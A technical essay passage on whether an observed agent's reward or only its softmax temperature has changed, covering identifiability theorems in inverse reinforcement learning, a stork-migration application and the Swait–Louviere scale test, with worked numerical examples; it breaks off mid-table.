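Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where functions that rank all policies alike are at distance 0. They prove that reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can be at distance 1 in another, even if the two environments' transition probabilities differ only slightly and in a single state. Behaviour that fits pure annealing in a test is therefore weak evidence about what the agent would do elsewhere, unless the auditor can rule out compensating changes on other grounds.

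### Whether intensity is a fact of its own

A defender of the original argument could accept all this and still hold that a uniform rescaling that leaves no quantity fixed changes nothing. The opposing view is that how strongly an agent wants something is a fact about the agent, whether or not its choices reveal it.

The dispute depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes revealed preference theory, popular among economists, on which preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On that theory, if two people would make the same choices, their preferences can't differ in intensity. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On their view, two people could rank every option alike, gambles included, even if one finds some options excellent and others torture while the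 other finds none of them very good. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) observe that microeconomics courses typically treat it as meaningless to ask which of two people would value a good more, while public economics has long used formulas that take individual utilities as inputs.

Choices between gambles can at best measure how strong one preference is relative to another, and even that takes extra assumptions. Suppose a person is indifferent between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their utility for $40 is then halfway between their utilities for nothing and for $100. That could be because the first $40 matters as much to them as the next $60, or because every dollar matters equally and they dislike risk. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out conditions under which utility from gambles can be read as strength of preference. In *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*,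 Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two measures to agree, up to a scale and a constant.

Another old idea, which Argenziano and Gilboa take from the economist Francis Edgeworth, is to use the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, as a common unit of utility. If "reliably" means choosing the better option 75% of the time, a softmax agent's just-noticeable difference is λ log 3, or about 1.10λ. The gap of 2 between A and C is then 0.9 units at λ = 2 and 3.6 units at λ = 0.5. The number of units quadruples with no change in the rewards, because the unit shrinks with the temperature. This amounts to defining intensity as reward divided by λ, which the choices already revealed.

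Evidence for the opposing view would have to come from a measurement that responds differently to reward and to temperature. A measure of how much a person wants something, such as a self-report or a bodily response, should rise when the stakes rise and stay the same when the person's choices only become noisier. The measure's scale must also stay fixed. Someone who rates their wanting at 5 out of 10 in January and 8 in March may want the thing more, or may be using the numbers differently. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, find the same problem in a standard framework for combining people's welfare, which can't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of measurement scale. They address it by representing the scales explicitly.

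For software, the question can have a definite answer. The algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues stores its temperature as a separate number, so an engineer can look it up. A program that stores only the ratio of reward to temperature has neither number stored separately. Nobody knows in advance which kind a trained neural network is. To find out, a researcher would need to find one internal quantity that scales all the log-odds together when altered, and another that also changes how the agent trades reward against penalties of fixed size. Without a mechanism or a fixed quantity to supply a unit, the claim that an agent wants everything twice as much has no clear meaning.

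### What "the reward changed" can mean

Whether the reward has changed also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the reward. Carroll and colleagues model a person with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They informally define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output then.

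The definition is practical, but it can make annealing count as a change of reward. If the best method assumed a constant temperature, it would output growing rewards for an agent that had only cooled. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that learning methods mix preferences with other things. One of their examples is a method that infers from an unskilled chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose.

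Carroll and colleagues are also reluctant to count every change in evaluation as a change of reward. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want an assistant to serve another, but they think it's debatable whether the person's reward has changed. If someone's wishes change only because they have learned something about the world, calling this a change of reward seems strange to them. An analyst could include hunger and beliefs in the state and use a single reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle which of a person's successive evaluations an AI system should serve. The single function is useful for an auditor's narrower question, because if hunger or new information explains the different choices, the reward function has stayed the same. But the auditor has to decide what belongs in the state before comparing January with March, since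 almost any change of reward could be explained away afterwards by adding enough detail to the state.

### Three kinds of reward change

Once the description of the state is settled, we can classify a change of reward by its effect in the environment where the observer watches the agent. The examples start from rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

| Kind of change | What happens to the reward | What the observer sees at constant λ | Example |
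|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | Every reward, cost and penalty grows or shrinks by the same factor | More or less consistent choices, as after a change of temperature | 4, 2, 0 |
| Relative change | A trade-off between outcomes on offer changes | With enough options, a pattern that no single temperature explains | 2, 1, 1 |
| Hidden change | Some rewards change without affecting any choice on offer | The same behaviour as before | 2, 1, 3, with only A and B on offer |

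Some hidden changes are harmless, such as adding 10 to every reward in a one-off choice. Others, like the rise in C's reward, change the agent's behavior as soon as it can act on them.

The same change of reward can be classified differently depending on which options an observer offers. When the report-writing agent's rewards for A, B and C went from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 3, an auditor who offered all three options would have seen a relative change. For the auditor who offered only A and B, the rewards doubled uniformly and the change in C was hidden.

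## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover, and what it assumes about temperature

An auditor who could recover an agent's reward in January and again in March could compare the two. Several theorems in inverse reinforcement learning give conditions under which an observer can recover a reward up to an added constant. Most of them assume that the temperature λ is known and is the same in every observation, but this auditor is unsure of its value and of whether it changed.

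### Every reward that fits a policy

An entropy-regularised agent chooses action a with probability exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/λ). Taking logarithms, writing out Q_soft and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) ]

where v is the agent's soft value. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues adds that v can be any function of the state at all. To see why, pick any v, define r by this formula, and try v as the solution of the soft Bellman equation. The terms in v(s′) cancel, which leaves λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). This equals v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v really is the soft value for this reward, and π is the agent's policy.

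Counting free numbers gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state. A one-off choice has a single state, so its one free number is the additive constant.

The freedom matters more with more states. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, staying or switching with equal probability at every step, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A reward of zero for everything fits this behaviour. So does a reward of 1 for staying in the left room, 10 for leaving it, −9 for entering it and 0 for staying in the right room. Under this second reward, the left room is worth 10 more than the right one, but the penalty for entering it exactly cancels the discounted advantage.

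The two rewards no longer produce the same behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the door into the left room starts to jam half the time. With zero rewards, the agent still tries the door half the time. With the other reward, it tries the door only about 2% of the time, because it loses the full 9 on every attempt but gets in on only half of them.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem numerically with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave a fitting algorithm the exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, and ran it from six random starting points. It found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. More data could not have helped, because the algorithm already had the exact policy.

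Over a finite horizon, the reward and v may both depend on time:

r_t(s, a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ · E[ v_{t+1}(s′) ]

Each step now has n free numbers. Setting them all to zero gives λ_0 log π_t, the same reward that reproduced any sequence of policies in the discussion of annealing. Estimation is also harder, as Cao and colleagues point out, because the observer needs many episodes to learn what the agent does at each step. An auditor who follows one agent for a year sees only one episode, and so must assume something about how fast the reward can change.

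### The same freedom for a Boltzmann-rational agent

Skalse and Abate extend the analysis of ambiguity to Boltzmann-rational agents, which Cao and colleagues did not cover. Such an agent's policy fixes Q\*(s, a) up to a number for each state. Writing v(s) for the highest action value in state s, the rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = λ log [ π(a|s) / max over b of π(b|s) ] + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) ]

Again v can be any function of the state, so the reward has n free numbers for either kind of agent. But the first term differs, so an observer who mistakes one kind of agent for the other can infer a wrong reward. The entropy-regularised agent in the earlier example went through the door to the two-button room 65% of the time. An observer who knew the buttons' rewards but took the agent to be Boltzmann-rational would conclude that walking through that door itself gave 0.62 more reward than walking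 through the other.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that an action leads to. The ambiguity then includes both adjustments from the discussion of utility that left the ranking of policies unchanged. One of them moves reward between an action's possible results, which matters for the jammed door. If the agent loses the 9 only when it gets into the left room, the expected loss falls along with the chance of success, and the agent still tries the door half the time. Whether the two rewards predict different behaviour therefore depends on whether the agent loses the 9 when it fails to get in, which the original behaviour could not reveal.

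### Observations that restore the reward

A single policy reflects immediate rewards and the value of later states together, but an observer can separate them by also watching the agent under a different discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can take a reward of x and stop, or wait one step and receive y. The observer knows that waiting has no reward of its own and that λ is 1. The log-odds of waiting are then γy − x. At a single γ, this gives one equation in two unknowns. If the log-odds are 1.7 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5, then y must be 1.2/0.4 = 3, and x must be 1. An experimenter could lower the discount factor by adding a known risk that the episode ends before the next step.

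Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues is the general version. It concerns two entropy-regularised agents that share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies unchanged. Adding w(s) − γE[w(s′)] to the reward leaves the first agent's policy unchanged, and adding the corresponding expression with some other function w̃ leaves the second agent's policy unchanged. The theorem therefore requires that whenever these two expressions are equal for every state and action, w or w̃ is constant. When Cao and colleagues gave their algorithm a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25 alongside the original 0.95, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

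In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this requirement into one an observer can check. For n states and k actions, they arrange two agents' discount factors and transition probabilities in a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that all but one of its columns are independent. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The condition extends to three or more agents.

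No number of agents is enough to recover the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own past, because an extra reward for sunny days then can't affect any choice. Rolland and colleagues met this problem in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed. They could still recover the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and investment. They also proved that an observer doesn't always need the full reward to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. In a grid world with wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under other patterns, although the reward stayed ambiguous.

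A single agent in a single environment can be enough if its reward is constant over time and the horizon is finite. Kim and colleagues proved this for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended the result in their Theorem 4. At the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on where each action leads. Since the immediate rewards are the same at both steps, any difference between the agent's choices reveals the values of the next states. For this to work in general, the agent must be able to reach every state by the last step, and different sequences of actions must divide its time among the states in enough independent ways.

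Suppose an agent starts in a hall and acts for two steps. In the hall it can stay, for a reward of 0, or move to a room, for a reward of 1. In the room it can only remain, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent moves 67% of the time at the first step and, if it is still in the hall, 73% of the time at the second. An observer who knows λ and sets the reward for staying to 0 can calculate the other two rewards from these two percentages.

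### Chosen environments and a perfect maximiser

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the agent as a perfect maximiser, which has no temperature, and let the observer choose the environments. They distinguish two reasons why the observer may fail to identify a reward. Some rewards represent the same incentives in different ways, like prices in dollars and in cents, and no experiment can separate them. Others represent different incentives, but no experiment so far has distinguished them.

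If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, a short series of experiments removes the second problem. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. For each other state, the observer then uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern method for measuring utility, which offers the agent a choice between staying in that state forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is close to indifferent, halving the range of possible odds each time. Because the observer can test many states at once, 16 states need about four experiments to find the best state, four to find the worst and seven to place the others to within 1% of the range from worst to best.

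Amin and Singh recover a reward function scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. They can't recover the actual scale, because a perfect maximiser behaves the same way at every scale. Cao and colleagues recover the reward, including its scale, up to a constant, but they assume that λ is known.

### When the temperature is unknown or moves

As with a single policy, an observer who assumes the wrong λ gets only the scale of the reward wrong, provided that λ is the same in both environments. The second environment removes the freedom in v but does not help identify λ. For the investing firm, doubling the assumed λ would double all three weights.

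The situation is worse if the temperature differs between the two environments. Writing subscripts for the environments, the true reward satisfies

λ₁ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[ v₁(s′) ] = λ₂ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[ v₂(s′) ]

Cao et al. and Rolland et al. use the same λ on both sides. An observer who does the same with λ₁ adds an error of (λ₁ − λ₂) log π₂(a|s) to the right-hand side. This error varies from action to action, so it can't be ignored as a constant could. Depending on the environments, the observer will find a wrong reward or none.

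An observer who wrongly assumes a constant temperature can infer the wrong rewards for the agent that could take x or wait for y. The agent's true rewards are x = 1 and y = 3. Suppose the observer watches it first at γ = 0.9, when its temperature λ is 1, and later at γ = 0.5, when λ has fallen to 0.5. The log-odds of waiting are still 1.7 in the first case, and 1.0 in the second. Assuming λ = 1 throughout, the observer calculates y = 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and x = −0.125. These rewards fit both observations perfectly, but they imply that the agent dislikes x, which it actually wants.

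The error is larger when the two environments are more alike. If the second discount factor had been 0.8, the observer would have inferred x = −11.6 and y = −11 from the same fall in temperature. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't become large errors in the reward. An unnoticed change of temperature is another such error, but more data doesn't shrink it. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues can't detect it either, because λ doesn't appear in their matrix.

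More observations can reveal that something is wrong. At γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the agent waits 33% of the time, but the rewards of −0.125 and 1.75 predict 57%. No single pair of rewards fits all three observations at one temperature. A test for a shared reward at different temperatures can start from such a mismatch. With 10 states and 5 actions, two environments give 50 equations for 20 unknown values, so a change of temperature will usually leave no exact solution. A fitting algorithm that minimises the total error will still return some reward, and with limited data the observer may mistake the remaining error for sampling noise.

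The same mistake is possible with a constant reward over a finite horizon, because the method treats every change in the agent's choices as information about the future. The table shows what an observer would infer about the agent in the hall if the agent's temperature fell between the two steps but the observer assumed λ = 1 at both.

| Temperature at the two steps | Moves at step 1 | Moves at step 2, if still in the hall | Inferred reward for moving | Inferred reward for the room |
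|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 67% | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.5, fall not expected | 67% | 88% | 2 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 0.5, fall expected | 72% | 88% | 2 | 0.95 |

Moving to the room and remaining there are worth the same, but after an unexpected fall in temperature, the observer would conclude that moving is worth nearly three times as much. If staying and moving had led to the same place, a constant reward at a constant temperature would have required the same percentage at both steps, so the observer would have noticed that no reward fitted.

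Cao and colleagues do allow for one quantity that could reveal the temperature λ, a known reward for the state in which the agent finishes. If the observer knows the size of this reward in fixed units, it can't be rescaled along with the other rewards, so with enough steps the observer can also determine the temperature. Kim and colleagues assume that this final reward is zero, so it gives no fixed reference for the size of the others.

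Whether the temperature is likely to change depends on where the second environment comes from. Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could watch one expert adapt as its environment changes, instead of finding several experts. An auditor would naturally use their results this way, but a constant λ is least plausible in this case, because an agent that is still learning usually explores less over time.

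Changes of temperature cause less trouble for Amin and Singh's experiments. When the odds make a gamble exactly as good as a state, a softmax agent chooses each half the time, whatever its temperature. This is true for both kinds of softmax agent because Amin and Singh give the agent two actions in every state, so entropy favours neither option. An observer who looks only for those odds can therefore recover the relative rewards of an agent whose temperature changes between experiments, although a softmax agent needs many more trials than a perfect maximiser. The experiments don't measure the scale of the rewards, and they require far more control over the environment than most observers have.

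### Fixing the scale by rule

An observer can get a single value for λ by adopting a rule about the size of the reward. This rule is a normalisation, which picks one of the many descriptions that fit the data equally well, whereas additional information would rule some of them out. It isn't always clear whether a published estimate of temperature depends on a normalisation or on such information.

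*The Missing Coefficients* normalises the weights by requiring them to add up to 1. Suppose a user's choices between texts give ratios of weight to temperature of 2, 1 and 1 for coherence, surprise and complexity. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the temperature is 0.25, which is 1 divided by the sum of the ratios. The paper sets out this calculation and uses the weights to combine several specialised language models into one that suits the user. Only the relative size of the weights matters for that purpose.

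When an analyst compares two dates, the rule affects how relative changes are described as well as uniform ones. Suppose the user comes to care twice as much about the first quality and nothing else changes, so the ratios become 4, 1 and 1. The weights become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the temperature falls to 0.17. According to this description, the user cares less about the other two qualities and has become more consistent. An analyst who instead fixed the second weight at 1 would report that the first weight had doubled and the temperature had stayed the same. The data support both reports equally. Fixing the second weight would add information, and so serve as an anchor, only if the analyst had independent reason to believe that the user's concern for that quality hadn't changed.

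Some normalisations are easy to miss. Cao and colleagues observe that the popular maximum-entropy methods of inverse reinforcement learning are analogous to assuming that λ is 1 and every state has the same value. An analyst who applied such a method to successive months of data would report all cooling as growth in reward. The reverse happens when the weights must add up to 1.

### Temperatures for migrating storks

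*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) models agents that differ in temperature as well as reward. The data are trajectories, such as the routes of migrating birds, that are not labelled by group. Each trajectory comes from an entropy-regularised agent with one of K reward functions and one of H temperatures, in any combination. The aim is to recover the rewards, the temperatures and the share of trajectories with each combination.

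Two rules make the answer unique. The rewards in each state must average zero over the actions, which removes the n free numbers in v. The rewards across all states and actions must have a root-mean-square size of 1, which removes the remaining ambiguity between reward and temperature. For the agent that chose among A, B and C, the rewards become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and its temperatures in February and March become 1.22 and 0.61. The results would be the same if the agent's rewards had doubled and its temperature had not changed.

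Under these rules, Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine everything in the model, including the numbers K and H, if the observer knows the environment and the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof first shows that two centred rewards with the same policy must have the same ratio r/λ, so the behaviour determines this ratio. Since the reward has size 1 by definition, the ratio has size 1/λ, which gives λ and then r.

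Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model with one common temperature can't reproduce a mixture of several temperatures, even if it has as many reward functions as the mixture has combinations of reward and temperature. The proof applies only to rewards of size 1, so it doesn't establish that temperature differences are real. Without that restriction, a model with one temperature and rewards of different sizes would fit exactly as well. The paper's simulations don't test this alternative, because the simulated rewards all have size 1 too. They do show that the method can estimate the model's parameters when its assumptions hold. It chose the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in at least 90% of runs.

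The main application is to white storks tagged in south-west Germany. The data cover 140 autumn journeys by 79 birds, recorded as daily moves on a map of 20-kilometre squares. Zhu and colleagues compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters. The best model had four reward functions and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, which is strong evidence that the storks' ratios r/λ differ in size as well as in direction. The evidence for exactly four reward functions is weak, since a model with three scored only 1.75 points worse. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these data, because for 12 reward-temperature combinations and 7,893 squares it requires trajectories of at least 189,431 steps, and the data contain only about 74 per stork. That length is sufficient but not necessary, and the rewards in this application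 have only five adjustable features, so shorter trajectories may well be enough.

The reward functions differ in how they trade off options such as flying on and staying put, and these differences don't depend on the rule about size. One reward function favoured flying south-west and was more common among young birds, whose average age was 0.17 years. Another favoured staying in the north, and the birds with that reward averaged 2.4 years old.

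The temperatures are harder to interpret. Birds with higher temperatures took less direct routes and tended to fly ahead of others with the same reward function. Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that storks at the front of a flock search for rising air, while those behind follow more regular paths. Such searching could explain the irregular movement at the front. But the birds with the highest temperature would behave exactly the same at the lowest temperature if all their rewards were cut to 52% of their values, so the routes alone can't show whether these birds explore more or care less about where they end up.

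The model also holds each bird's reward and temperature constant from August to October. A young stork that searched widely in August and flew steadily by October would get a single temperature in between. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work let both reward and temperature change over time.

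## Testing for a pure temperature change with log-odds

An auditor who can't measure an agent's temperature can still test whether a change of temperature alone would explain a change in its choices. In a one-off choice with fixed rewards, changing the temperature from λ₁ to λ₂ multiplies every log-odds by the same positive factor, c = λ₁/λ₂, so the auditor can check the data for this pattern.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at λ = 1. The agent might then cool to λ = 0.5, or A's reward might rise to 4 while everything else stays the same:

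| | Log-odds, A over C | Log-odds, B over C | Shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Temperature halves | 4 | 2 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| A's reward rises to 4 | 4 | 1 | 94%, 5%, 2% |

A's log-odds over C double in both cases, so an auditor who watched only those two options could not distinguish the cases. B's log-odds double only if the agent cooled. On a graph with an axis for each column of log-odds, the points (2, 1) and (4, 2) lie on a line through the origin, and (4, 1) is not on that line.

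For more than two dates, we can put the log-odds in a matrix with a row for each date and a column for each option except C. If only the temperature changed, each row is the same list of reward differences divided by that date's λ. The rows are then all multiples of one another, so the matrix has *rank one*. The agent that cooled from January to March has the rows (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (4, 2). The multiples must also be positive. If the rewards became −2, −1 and 0, the row would be (−2, −1), a negative multiple of the others, which no change of temperature could produce.

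With T dates and n options, there are T(n − 1) independent log-odds. The fixed-reward model fits them with T + n − 2 free parameters: T temperatures and n − 1 reward differences, minus one because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. That leaves (T − 1)(n − 2) independent restrictions that the data can violate. Three options at two dates give one restriction, and five options at twelve dates give 33.

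### Ties, reversals and pairs of options

In a one-off choice, a change of temperature cannot reverse a preference or break an exact tie. A tie means the log-odds are zero, and zero times any factor is still zero. If an agent was truly indifferent between A and B in January and prefers A in March, their relative reward has changed.

Exact ties are hard to establish from data, though. If A is worth 0.1 more than B, the agent chooses A over B 52% of the time at λ = 1 and 60% at λ = 0.25. An auditor with 100 choices from each date could easily mistake the 52% for a tie and conclude that the tie had later been broken. A reversal is better evidence, provided both shares are clearly on opposite sides of 50%.

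With only two options, n − 2 is zero, so the test can detect only a reversal of preference. Pairwise choices can still support the test if the pairs connect at least three options. Offering A against C in some trials and B against C in others gives the same two log-odds as offering all three together. Adding trials of A against B also checks the softmax model itself, because the log-odds of A over C should equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C 88% of the time.

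### The Swait–Louviere test

Log-odds from real data are never exactly proportional, because the observed shares contain sampling error. The auditor needs to know whether they depart from proportionality by more than chance would explain. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for this in 1993 for choice modelling, the field that infers what people value from what they choose. Adamowicz, Louviere and Swait (1998), in *Introduction to Attribute-Based Stated Choice Methods*, explain that researchers wanted to combine survey choices with real market choices, which were unlikely to be equally noisy. If the two sources differ only in noise, the coefficients estimated from them should be proportional.

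Sawtooth Software's *Becoming an Expert in Conjoint Analysis* sets out the procedure, which compares four fitted models. For an agent observed at two dates, they are:

1. a softmax model of the first date only;
2. a softmax model of the second date only;
3. a single model of both dates, with the same rewards and the same temperature;
4. a single model of both dates, with the same rewards but a free factor c between the temperatures.

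Each model has a *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the choices the agent actually made. Call these LL₁, LL₂, LL_same and LL_c. The first step tests whether the rewards are the same up to scale:

D_reward = 2 · (LL₁ + LL₂ − LL_c)

If this number is too large, the auditor concludes that relative rewards changed and stops. Otherwise, the second step tests whether c differs from 1:

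D_temperature = 2 · (LL_c − LL_same)

Ordinary software for softmax models has no setting for c, but Adamowicz and colleagues describe a way to estimate it. The analyst multiplies all the variables in the second data set by a trial value of c, fits one model to both data sets, and repeats this over a grid of values. The log-likelihood has a single peak, at the best estimate of c. They warn that the standard errors from this method are too small, because the final fit treats c as known. This affects the error bars on individual rewards but not the two tests, which use only log-likelihoods.

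Suppose an auditor has 500 of the agent's choices from before the change and 500 from after it. Before the change, the agent chose A 333 times, B 122 times and C 45 times. The counts in this example are the model's expected values, so a real sample would vary around them.

| What happened | Later choices of A, B, C | D_reward | D_temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature halved | 433, 59, 8 | 0.0 | 64 |
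| A's reward rose to 4 | 468, 23, 9 | 6.8 | not calculated |

If the models differ in fit only by chance, each statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The cooled agent passes the first test and fails the second, which is the correct result. The other agent fails the first test. In the fourth model's best fit to this agent, the temperature falls to 0.41 and B's log-odds over C rise from 0.70 to 1.70, but they actually stayed at about 1.

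The auditor needs many choices for this test. Although A's reward doubled in the example, 100 choices at each date in the same proportions would have given a D_reward of only 1.4. With that many choices, the test would detect the change about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need nearly 600 choices at each date.

### Counting the degrees of freedom

The threshold of 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions under test. If each softmax model has K coefficients, the two separate models have 2K and the model with a free c has K + 1, so the first test has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. With three options, K is 2, because only the advantages of A and B over C matter.

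Sawtooth Software gives K + 1 degrees of freedom instead, which is the number of parameters in the fourth model rather than the number of restrictions it imposes. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Likelihood ratio test*, follow the usual rule that a test of whether K coefficients are all zero has K degrees of freedom. In the example, using three degrees of freedom would raise the threshold to 7.81, so the test would not reject a pure drop in temperature for the agent whose reward for A doubled, which has a statistic of 6.8.

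Dividing all the coefficients by one of them also shows why the count is K − 1. Hess (2026) does this in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* for travellers who care about cost, time and the number of transfers. Dividing by the cost coefficient turns the other coefficients into amounts of money. Suppose a traveller loses 1 unit of reward per pound, 0.2 per minute and 2 per transfer. Saving an hour is then worth £12 and avoiding a transfer is worth £2. If the traveller's temperature halves, all three coefficients double and both prices stay the same. There are K − 1 such prices, and a change of temperature can't alter any of them.

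Hess contrasts this pure scale effect with a change in sensitivity to cost alone. If the traveller's sensitivity to cost halves, saving an hour becomes worth £24 and avoiding a change £4. But avoiding a change is still worth ten minutes, so an auditor who compared only time with changes could not distinguish this from a pure scale effect. The test should include every coefficient that could have changed.

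The test should also apply c to all of the log-odds. Hess points out that a multiplier isn't a scale parameter if it leaves out the constants that some models give to particular options. These constants can matter even in simple tasks. In an experiment from *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, a participant repeatedly clicked on the redder of two boxes. The redder box appeared equally often on each side, but the participant favoured one side about 60% of the time, possibly because of a dominant left eye or an easier mouse movement. A softmax model can represent this as a small reward for that side. If the participant's temperature then fell, the log-odds from this reward would grow along with the rest, and an analyst who held them fixed could wrongly reject a pure change of temperature.

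A large advantage of working with coefficients rather than the options' own log-odds is that the agent doesn't have to face the same options at both dates, as long as the same attributes describe both sets.

Choice modellers have used the test to compare time periods as well as groups. *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) used it to check whether data from different seasons could share one set of preferences, and accepted a pass at the 1% level. Such a strict level helps researchers avoid rejecting a shared model by accident, but it suits an auditor less well because it makes a real change of reward easier to miss.

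With T dates, the first test has (K − 1)(T − 1) degrees of freedom. Adamowicz and colleagues consider the grid search impractical for three or more data sets, but an analyst can estimate all the temperatures together by maximum likelihood. Comparing each month only with the one before works poorly by comparison, because over a year, eleven such tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm roughly 40% of the time, and a slow drift in the reward could still go undetected in all of them.

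### Choices with later consequences

For an entropy-regularised agent in a sequential problem, log-odds need not stay proportional when the temperature changes, because λ also affects the value of future choices. The formula for the rewards that fit a policy gives the right test. Suppose that an auditor has two policies from the same environment. They can come from the same reward, at temperatures λ₁ and λ₂, only if

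λ₁ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ · E[ v₁(s′) ] = λ₂ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ · E[ v₂(s′) ]

for some soft values v₁ and v₂. Divide by λ₂, and write c for λ₁/λ₂ and d(s) for (v₂(s) − v₁(s))/λ₂. Then

log π₂(a|s) = c · log π₁(a|s) + γ · E[ d(s′) ] − d(s)

The converse also holds. If some positive c and some function d satisfy this equation everywhere, the auditor can choose any λ₁ and v₁, set λ₂ = λ₁/c and v₂ = v₁ + λ₂d, and get one reward that fits both policies. So the two policies are consistent with a shared reward exactly when such a c and d exist.

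With n states and k actions, there are nk equations, one for each action in each state, and n + 1 unknowns, which are c and the n values of d. The test can therefore fail in n(k − 1) − 1 ways, or 39 for 10 states and 5 actions. With a single state, as in a one-off choice between two dates, the number is k − 2. Two actions per state are now enough if there are at least two states, because all the states share the same c. The equations are linear in the unknowns, so they are easy to solve.

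Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another removes d(s):

new log-odds = c · (old log-odds) + γ · ( E[ d(s′) | a ] − E[ d(s′) | b ] )

If both actions lead to the same next states, the last term is zero and the log-odds are proportional again. Otherwise, the last term corrects for the changed value of the future. Because of this correction, an agent can reverse a preference as its temperature falls, as in the example of the eight useless buttons.

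In the two-step problem from the discussion of annealing, the agent either takes a reward of 1 now or waits and then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, with γ = 0.9. At each date it treats its current temperature as permanent.

| | Takes the reward now | Picks the better option after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Before, at λ = 1 | 45% | 73% |
| Temperature halves | 52% | 88% |
| The better later option rises to 2, at λ = 1 | 29% | 88% |

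The second choice has no later consequences, so its log-odds give c directly. They rise from 1 to 2 in both changed cases, so c = 2. The equation for the same choice then gives d = −0.50. At the first choice, the old log-odds of taking the reward were −0.18. The equation predicts new log-odds of 2 × (−0.18) + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.09, or a 52% probability of taking the reward. The cooled agent matches this prediction, but the agent whose later reward rose is far from it.

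An auditor who expected simple proportionality would have predicted log-odds of −0.36, or a probability of 41%, at the first choice. With enough data, they would have wrongly rejected a pure temperature change for an agent whose only change was a lower temperature.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the correct test is simple proportionality, with the same factor c in every state. This test can again fail in n(k − 1) − 1 ways, but the two tests give different results on the same data, so the auditor must first decide which kind of agent to assume. Both tests also assume that an entropy-regularised agent isn't planning for a future change of temperature. If it is, the test can fail even though the reward stayed the same.

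The auditor needs more data than for one-off choices, because they have to estimate the transition probabilities as well as the policies. The counting method of Cao and colleagues needs many visits to every state for both. In the two-step problem, the auditor learns about the second choice only when the agent waits. As an agent's temperature falls, it tends to settle into a few routes and stop visiting the states where the auditor most needs more data.

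### How precisely choices measure log-odds

For two options, when the agent picks the preferred one with probability p in each of N independent trials, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is approximately

1 / √( N · p · (1 − p) )

With 100 trials, this gives:

| Share of the preferred option | Log-odds | Standard error | Error as a share of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 50% |
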